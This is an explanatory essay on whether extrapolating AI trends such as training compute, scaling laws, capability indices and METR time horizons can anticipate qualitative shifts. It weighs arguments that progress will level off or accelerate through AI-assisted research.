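# Can Trend Extrapolation Anticipate Qualitative Shifts in AI Capabilities?

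## What is extrapolated, and what counts as a qualitative shift

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve. Demographers project population this way, and chip makers spent decades planning around Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. The method has gained influence in artificial intelligence (AI) because several measures of AI systems have risen steadily for years. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then used to answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks.

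It is much less settled whether people can predict a qualitative shift, meaning a change in kind, by extrapolating steady progress. They disagree partly about the evidence, and partly because they extrapolate different quantities and mean different things by "a change in kind".

### Growth, doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount each period, and exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor each period. Starting from 1, a quantity that gains 1 each period reaches 11 after ten periods, while one that doubles reaches 1,024.

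On an ordinary chart the doubling quantity looks flat for a long while and then almost vertical, which makes it hard to read. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. If a quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every D days, its value after t days is

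y = y₀ × 2^(t/D)

and taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

If a quantity doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) per year. A doubling time of one year gives a factor of 2, six months gives about 4, and four months gives about 8. If an AI system can complete tasks that take a person 1 hour, and this length doubles every four months, it reaches 8 hours after one year, 64 after two, and 512, or about three months of full-time work, after three. With a doubling time of seven months, it reaches only 11 hours after two years and 35 after three. Two trends that look similar on a short stretch of a chart can therefore be far apart a few years later.

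Many quantities have a ceiling, and the usual model for them is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off. Suppose a system answers 1% of the questions on a test correctly, and the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) double every year. The yearly scores are roughly 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84 and 91%. The yearly gains grow until the score reaches about 50%, the inflection point, and then shrink. Someone whose data ended in the third year could hardly distinguish this curve from an exponential one, because the first few scores roughly double each year.

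### The four quantities

**Computing power.** Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. For frontier models, the most capable of their day, it has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. It has therefore doubled every four and a half to six months. Compute measures what developers put into a model, so a forecaster also needs a way to relate it to what the model can do.

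The best-studied link involves training loss, which measures a language model's error in predicting text. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is zero for a probability of one, 0.69 for one half, and 2.3 for one tenth. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text, usually kept out of training.

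A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to compute, data or model size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss followed a power law in compute,

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is compute and C₀ a constant, provided that developers divided the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. A model with a loss of 3.0 would go to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and nothing else changes, the loss falls by about 8% a year. A power law appears as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, and on such axes the compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude.

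It cannot stay straight for ever. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. A common form of the law therefore includes a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, and the second term is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted a similar formula with separate terms for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the number of training tokens. It put the floor at about 1.82. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes about a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.89. The total loss falls by only 4%, but the part above the floor falls by more than half. The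 floor is itself an estimate, and the earlier fit that *Chinchilla Scaling* set out to replicate put it at 1.69 using the same set of experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model" because different regimes can have different slopes.

None of these formulas contains a term for arithmetic, translation or programming. They relate resources to average error over a body of text.

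**Benchmark and index scores.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues. A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, and the upward trend in scores cannot continue past that point.

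A capability index avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that the model's score follows an S-curve in the difference between them:

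score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1, and α sets its steepness. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because some models have been tested on more than one benchmark, a single fit can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, and a saturated benchmark still helps to place older models. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

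**Time horizons.** The time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an evaluation organisation, defines it on a page it keeps up to date, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as the task duration, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks, most of them in software. One task of about nine minutes was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one of eight hours was to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted an S-curve for each agent of success against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon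 is where the curve crosses one half. They plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

Time horizons are easy to overinterpret. An eight-hour horizon at 50% means that the agent fails half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, however long the agent itself takes. In the 2025 data, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. A horizon also applies only to the kind of task tested. METR (2026) estimated horizons for visual computer use to be 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

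Whether progress seems gradual or explosive depends partly on the unit, because a trend can be linear in one of these quantities and exponential in another. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rose by a constant 0.55 units a year at the frontier and tracked the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely. On their conversion, a rise of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, which means it doubles about every four months.

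### Three senses of "qualitative shift"

In the plainest sense, a qualitative shift is a sharp jump in one score. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition by versions of the language model GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. The loss fell smoothly over the same range. Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in small models and present in large ones.

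A forecaster can get the general trend right and miss a break of this sort. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its pass rate on most of a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. OpenAI reports that the loss prediction was nearly exact and the pass-rate predictions were close, except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The report still lists some abilities as hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, accuracy had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have forecast the wrong direction.

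People also speak of a qualitative shift when an ability arrives that nobody was measuring, even if it improves gradually. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models of different sizes as recommendation systems without training them for the task. To the researchers' surprise, the models could do it in a simple way, and larger models did it better. There was no sudden leap, but extending every benchmark trend then in use would not have predicted this ability, because researchers did not usually study large language models as recommendation systems. The problem is general, since a language model accepts any text as input and some of what it can do stays unknown until someone happens to ask for it.

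In the widest sense, a qualitative shift is a new kind of effect on the world, such as a change in how people work or in the balance between states. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when measurable social change begins. These can be decades apart. In American manufacturing, for example, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The delay may be shorter for software, which spreads quickly; ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months. Even so, Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be correct.

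In a forecasting track record, "the trend held" is a claim about a measured quantity. It doesn't show that someone foresaw a new ability or a social upheaval unless a further argument connects the two. Without such an argument, an unforeseen ability also doesn't show that the trend broke.

### Three views and a claim about the forecaster

People who extrapolate trends hold that steady trends will continue long enough to matter, and that we can use them to predict large changes. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky hopes to forecast "a qualitatively unfamiliar future" from trends in underlying facts such as the size and cost of AI models.

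Others expect the line to bend. Most of them expect an S-curve that levels off as money, data or ideas run short, but some expect the line to bend upward once AI systems do much of the work of AI research.

People who hold the remaining view may accept that the trend will continue in a straight line. They doubt that anyone can use it to predict which abilities will appear, or when, because many different sets of skills can produce the same smooth average.

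People who argue for extrapolating trends often also claim that the evidence is good enough and that the obstacle is the forecaster's own psychology. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond compares the months after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 to the moment when the sea has drawn back before a tsunami and most people on the beach carry on as before. On this account, people miss what is coming because they have poor intuition for exponential growth, because they don't like the conclusion, or because they are temperamentally inclined to wait for proof rather than extrapolate.

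## The case for following the trend lines

People who forecast from trend lines claim that a steady trend in a well-chosen quantity is better evidence about the next few years than how capable AI seems today. They seldom claim that exponential growth lasts forever, but they argue that anyone who expects the trend to stop soon should explain why it would stop then. Holden Karnofsky (2021), Julian Schrittwieser (2025) and Scott Alexander (2026) have each argued for part of this.

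### Watching the driver instead of the impression

In January 2020 COVID-19 had killed few people, and nothing in daily life suggested that schools would close and hospitals overflow. But case numbers, though small, were growing at a fast exponential rate. Some people extrapolated from that growth to a global emergency, and Karnofsky wants to forecast AI in the same way. He compares it to heating water from 70°F to 150°F. The water isn't bubbling yet, but it will boil at 212°F. Climatologists similarly forecast greenhouse gas emissions and work out the temperature from those. They expect far more warming than they would if they simply extended the temperature record of recent decades.

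Karnofsky prefers such underlying quantities because he distrusts trends in how impressive AI seems. If AI systems passed a fourth-grade science exam one year, a fifth-grade exam a little later, and so on up to Nobel-level research, anyone could predict decades ahead when they would reach that final level. But computers played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats in pictures. AI might also match insects first, then mice, then monkeys, in which case it would reach a fourth-grader's level only at the very end, with little warning. Researchers also disagree about what is impressive. Karnofsky has often heard one call a result huge and another call it minor.

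This way of forecasting need not produce early dates. In 2021 Karnofsky gave a probability of more than 10% that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would arrive by 2036, and about 50% by 2060. His analogies also involve known thresholds. Physicists know the boiling point of water, and health officials know how many beds their hospitals have, but nobody has measured how large or costly a model must be to do a scientist's work. To get a date from a trend in the driver, a forecaster has to estimate that threshold separately.

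Schrittwieser made the comparison with COVID-19 again in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a post that the marketing news site PPC Land dates to 27 September 2025. He argues that people see AI write programs but still make mistakes, and wrongly conclude that it will never do such work well or will matter little. Today's failure rate is little help in predicting next year's unless we also know how fast it is falling. Schrittwieser works at Anthropic, an AI company that sells such systems, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though he drew his data from METR and OpenAI.

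The history of technology offers some support for watching the driver. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the research group AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in past technologies. Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and their speed had risen slowly for about eighty years. In 1919 the first non-stop flight crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Aeroplanes had already been improving, but their speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole distance. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile similarly cut the time for a weapon to travel from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aeroplane speeds could plausibly have predicted this jump. They would have had to know to watch rockets, and roughly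 what range was enough.

### Why many small advances can add up to a steady line

Trend-followers argue that forecasters can predict AI's overall progress even if nobody can predict individual discoveries, because AI improves through many separate changes, such as faster chips, cleaner data and new training methods. Suppose that a year's progress is the sum of n independent advances of similar expected size, and that the typical error in predicting each one is as large as its expected size. The typical error in predicting the total is then 1/√n of its expected value, which is 50% for four advances and 10% for a hundred. Insurers use the same arithmetic to predict how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones.

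The famous breakthroughs are too few to produce a smooth trend on their own. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists six in about seventy years of work leading to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind most language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. If the trend is smooth, it must be because of the many smaller improvements between these breakthroughs, or because inputs such as computing power grew steadily.

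The arithmetic also depends on the advances being independent. If they all need the same money and chips, a shortage slows all of them at once, and the fluctuations don't average out. Grace would expect narrow trends to be jumpier than broad ones, but she isn't sure this holds. For example, the top speed of Volkswagens should jump around more than the top speed of all cars. But a narrow trend can rise quickly from below and overtake the broad one, as rockets did with the altitude record, and the broad trend then bends sharply upward.

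### Experts who expected the turn too early

The most common objection to extrapolating a rising AI trend is that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Alexander accepts this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), but points out that it doesn't tell us when growth will slow. He illustrates this with official forecasts of solar power and birth rates, and an attempt by a Wharton team to fit a flattening curve to METR's time horizons.

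The solar forecasts come from the *World Energy Outlook*, a regular report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted its projections against the solar capacity actually installed. He said in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy’s Rapid Growth* (2017) that every projection since 2002 had assumed the sector "would hardly grow or even contract". Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* notes that in Hoekstra's chart, the agency raised the starting point each year to match the latest figures, then drew a flat line from there. The 2018 edition went further, projecting that yearly demand would fall steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

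Governments had been adding policies that support renewables for years, and a line through past installations includes the effect of those additions, even if the person drawing it can't name the next policy. This weakens the defence that the agency could not have known about policies governments had yet to adopt. In 2022 the agency raised its forecast for all renewables to 76% above its 2020 forecast, and Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports that the agency attributed the latest revision to energy security concerns and new policies. The defence also fails to explain why even the agency's most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar's growth, as pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports.

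Alexander's other official example is the United Nations (UN), which kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten out in countries where they went on falling. Vistesen notes in *Falling global fertility, how far and how fast?* that the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 2.57 to 2.25 in the decade to 2023. The UN expected the decline to slow and the rate to stay above replacement, the level that keeps a population stable, until 2050. But at the pace of that decade, the rate would drop below replacement by 2027.

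The UN did have reasons for its projection. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the UN drew on the record of 39 countries when it assumed in 2024 that fertility would gradually rise to 1.4 births per woman by 2100 in countries whose populations have already peaked. The straight line must also fail at some point, because at that decade's pace women everywhere would stop having children in about 2093.

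These examples show that expert institutions can keep predicting a turn too early for many years. We can't use them to estimate how often such predictions are early, because Alexander picked them for being early. The same problem affects Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024), which compares past UN projections with the record of countries where fertility fell most steeply between 2010 and 2019. A country is on that list partly because its births fell faster than demographers expected, so the projections for it are likely to look too high. A fair count would also include correct predictions of a turn and trends that forecasters extended too far.

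### How long should an unexplained trend last?

If nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law: expect it to continue for about as long as it already has. For a trend that has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived this by assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If its total lifetime is L, the share that has already passed, T/L, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend has at least t years left if L is at least T + t, which is equivalent to T/L being at most T/(T + t). The probability of that is T/(T + t).

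Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, as is common, which makes T seven years. The chance of at least one more year is 7/8, or about 88%, and of two more years 7/9, or about 78%. It falls to 50% for seven more years and 25% for twenty-one. Alexander says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the mean of this kind of distribution is infinite, because the formula gives so much weight to very long lifetimes. The prediction is also very imprecise, since Gott's 95% range for a seven-year-old trend runs from about nine weeks to 273 years.

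Ord derives the same formula another way. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending each year, but we don't know what that chance is and treat every value between zero and some maximum as equally likely. Each year that the trend survives is evidence against the high values. If we average over the possible values, weighted by this evidence, the formula for a trend that has lasted a while is T/(T + t), or very close to it. The trend's yearly chance of ending stays the same as it survives, but we learn that this chance was probably low from the start.

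### Where the rule breaks down

The estimate depends on the start date. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and people can disagree about when that was. Training compute has grown at roughly its present pace since 2010, which makes T sixteen years and the chance of it continuing for two more years about 89%. Someone who thinks the present pace began only two years ago gets 50%. The remaining probability is the chance that the trend changes, which could mean speeding up as easily as slowing down.

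People also don't look at trends at random moments. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that most people notice fads only once they have become big. If forecasters take up a trend only in the second half of its life, the share of its life already past lies between one half and 1, and the chance of at least t more years, for t up to T, becomes 2T/(T + t) − 1. For a seven-year trend and two more years, that is 56% instead of 78%. The formula will also overestimate how long a trend will last if a forecaster searches a hundred measures and picks the one that has run straight for longest, because the length of that run is partly luck.

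The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more basic objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts Gott's argument for something whose age we don't know, but argues that once we know the age, the prediction depends on how long things of that kind usually last. If Π(x) is the share of them that last at least x years, the chance that something T years old lasts t more years is Π(T + t)/Π(T). This equals Gott's formula at every age only if Π(x) is proportional to 1/x, which means that things of that kind have no typical lifetime.

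Dogs have a typical lifespan. Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long. Gott declined the bets, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Gott's own tests had gone well. He applied the rule to the 44 plays running on and around Broadway on one day in 1993, and by 2016 all 42 that had closed had done so within his 95% ranges. Ord explains how both results can be true. Across a population, guessing that each member will last as long again as it already has is too high half the time and too low the other half, whatever the pattern of lifetimes. The guess can still be very bad for any one member. For example, it is too low for a puppy and too high for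 an old dog.

AI progress is also partly understood. Alexander himself says that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it, and he reports that forecasters who model AI in detail think developers can keep scaling at the present rate for another few years. Caves says that a time scale of this sort should displace the rule. Lindy's law gives an even chance of seven more years, and if compute grew fivefold each year, developers would then use about 78,000 times as much as now. Anyone with good reason to think this impossible should expect the compute trend to end sooner, though abilities might keep improving at the same pace if training methods improved faster.

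Experts can also be wrong about where a limit lies. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. From 1957, physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. According to Grace, researchers in 1987 found a material that superconducted at over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

### How often past trends broke

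AI Impacts measured 38 trends, from the height of the tallest structure to the price of books. The researchers extended each one as a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new advance equaled. They called a jump large if it equaled more than a hundred years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to leave little doubt.

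They found ten events that caused large, robust jumps and 53 that caused smaller or less certain ones. For example, explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons made them some two thousand times more powerful again. Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, but 32% of the trends had at least one because many of the records cover long periods. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends that they suspected would contain a jump. Neither of the two AI measures, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump.

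The line, then, was a good guide to any single year but did worse over longer periods. Grace counted a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should stop extending the old line, because faster progress may well follow.

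The study looked for sudden leaps forward, so it doesn't measure how often trends level off, but it includes a few that did. Egyptian builders went from a 62.5-metre pyramid to a 146.5-metre one in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. British warships grew so fast that a curve fitted to their sizes reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

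Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that broke. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, each taking over as the previous one reached its limits, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Someone using Lindy's law would have been most confident in the trend just before it ended, because the law implies more confidence the longer a trend has lasted. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out where the last engines would reach their limit, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay to go further.

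## Whether growth will level off or speed up, and what the data can show

Alexander recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands, but researchers understand part of what drives AI progress. The strongest argument that progress will slow is based on that understanding. Developers have achieved steady gains in capability by using exponentially growing amounts of computing power, which require exponentially growing amounts of money and electricity. No input can outgrow the economy for long, and when its growth slows, the progress that depends on it should slow too.

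### What a shortage of computing power would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this argument into a formula. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Time horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, and under the model's assumptions this means that one grows in proportion to the other:

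growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grew half as fast, a doubling time of seven months would become fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, an AI system with an even chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A system that could complete such a task with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. This delay is longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

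Whitfill and colleagues checked the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built with the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off a little at the top. They don't consider this decisive. They also assume that experiments limit algorithmic progress and that extra researchers, human or artificial, would not help, which excludes the main reason to expect growth to speed up.

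Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner because of how developers achieved their recent gains. Most training compute used to go into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text and gets feedback on every token. Since 2024, developers have added much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right. Developers have also let models use more compute on each question, called inference compute. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, Ord concludes that ten times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as three times as much inference.

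Reinforcement learning was cheap to expand while it took up a small share of the training budget. In February 2026 Ord estimated that developers could increase it about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and could afford roughly another tenfold increase after that. He therefore wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising anyway, because METR's chart leaves out the cost of running each task. This makes the chart a weak test of his forecast, and a better one would track the length of task an agent can complete for a fixed sum.

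The best reply is that the value of AI may be growing as fast as its cost, an argument that a commenter in the same thread drew from a post by OpenAI. Better models bring in more customers, whose payments buy the next round of compute. The argument fails if costs grow faster than time horizons and a task's value is exactly proportional to the time it takes a person. The commenter found that second condition implausible but had no data on how value rises with capability.

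*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. Revenue has thus roughly kept pace with chips, although investors still pay for most of the spending. But revenue that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, so revenue growth can only postpone the limit on spending unless AI also makes the whole economy grow much faster. Local opposition is another constraint, and led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

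### When AI speeds up AI research

Growth could speed up because AI systems can increasingly do AI research. Better systems would find better algorithms sooner, and those would produce still better systems. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues show that progress can fizzle out even when AI does all the research, if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

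They ask when progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They set the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The product of these two values and the gain in research productivity per index point therefore exceeds 1 only if that gain is at least 15%.

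They estimate that each additional point has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. The product, which is the size of each round of gains relative to the last, is then roughly 0.56. An algorithm that is 1% better leads, through better AI researchers, to a further gain of 0.56%, then 0.32%, with each round smaller than the last. Including the original 1%, the gains total about 2.3%. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

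This result is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of four is too high, which would make the feedback weaker still, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. They also list a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be above it. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

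METR then looked for an acceleration at Anthropic, where its researchers worked from August to October 2026 with access to internal test scores, training data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the speed-up, and they attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

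Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the scores include three internal models better than any the public has seen. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. METR cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Even a real doubling of speed would not show that the acceleration can sustain itself.

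Such a speed-up could also be brief. Suppose that two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, the total only halves, and then progress stops until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit.

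METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By then, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents had made only small contributions so far.

The acceleration may also stay narrow. Reinforcement learning suits tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but computers cannot easily check whether a research direction is promising. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's measurements in November, included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed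 tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

### How METR estimates a doubling time

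Much of the argument over whether growth will level off or speed up concerns one chart, METR's plot of time horizons against release dates. For each task, METR averages the times of the skilled people who completed it, or estimates a time if it has no measurement. It runs each AI agent on each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

The S-curve that METR then fits for each agent is

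p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit finds the 50% horizon h and the slope β. Suppose that h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86. The agent then has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one.

METR calculates the doubling time from the slope of a trend line fitted only to models that were at the frontier when they came out. The doubling time depends heavily on the year the line starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for three starting years, based on a larger set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable model in that release, had a horizon of 320 minutes, and the last column extends each trend from there.

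| Frontier models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years after Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 1,600 hours |

The same chart thus supports forecasts ranging from less than two weeks of full-time work to more than nine months. The shorter windows describe the recent pace better but contain fewer models. METR gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the period since 2024.

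The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. Expanding METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228 lowered the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. On the new suite, the two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the line between them steeper. METR corrected its modelling again in March 2026, cutting recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the fastest of the three rates.

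The doubling time is still more robust than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. To change the slope, an error has to affect long tasks more than short ones. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

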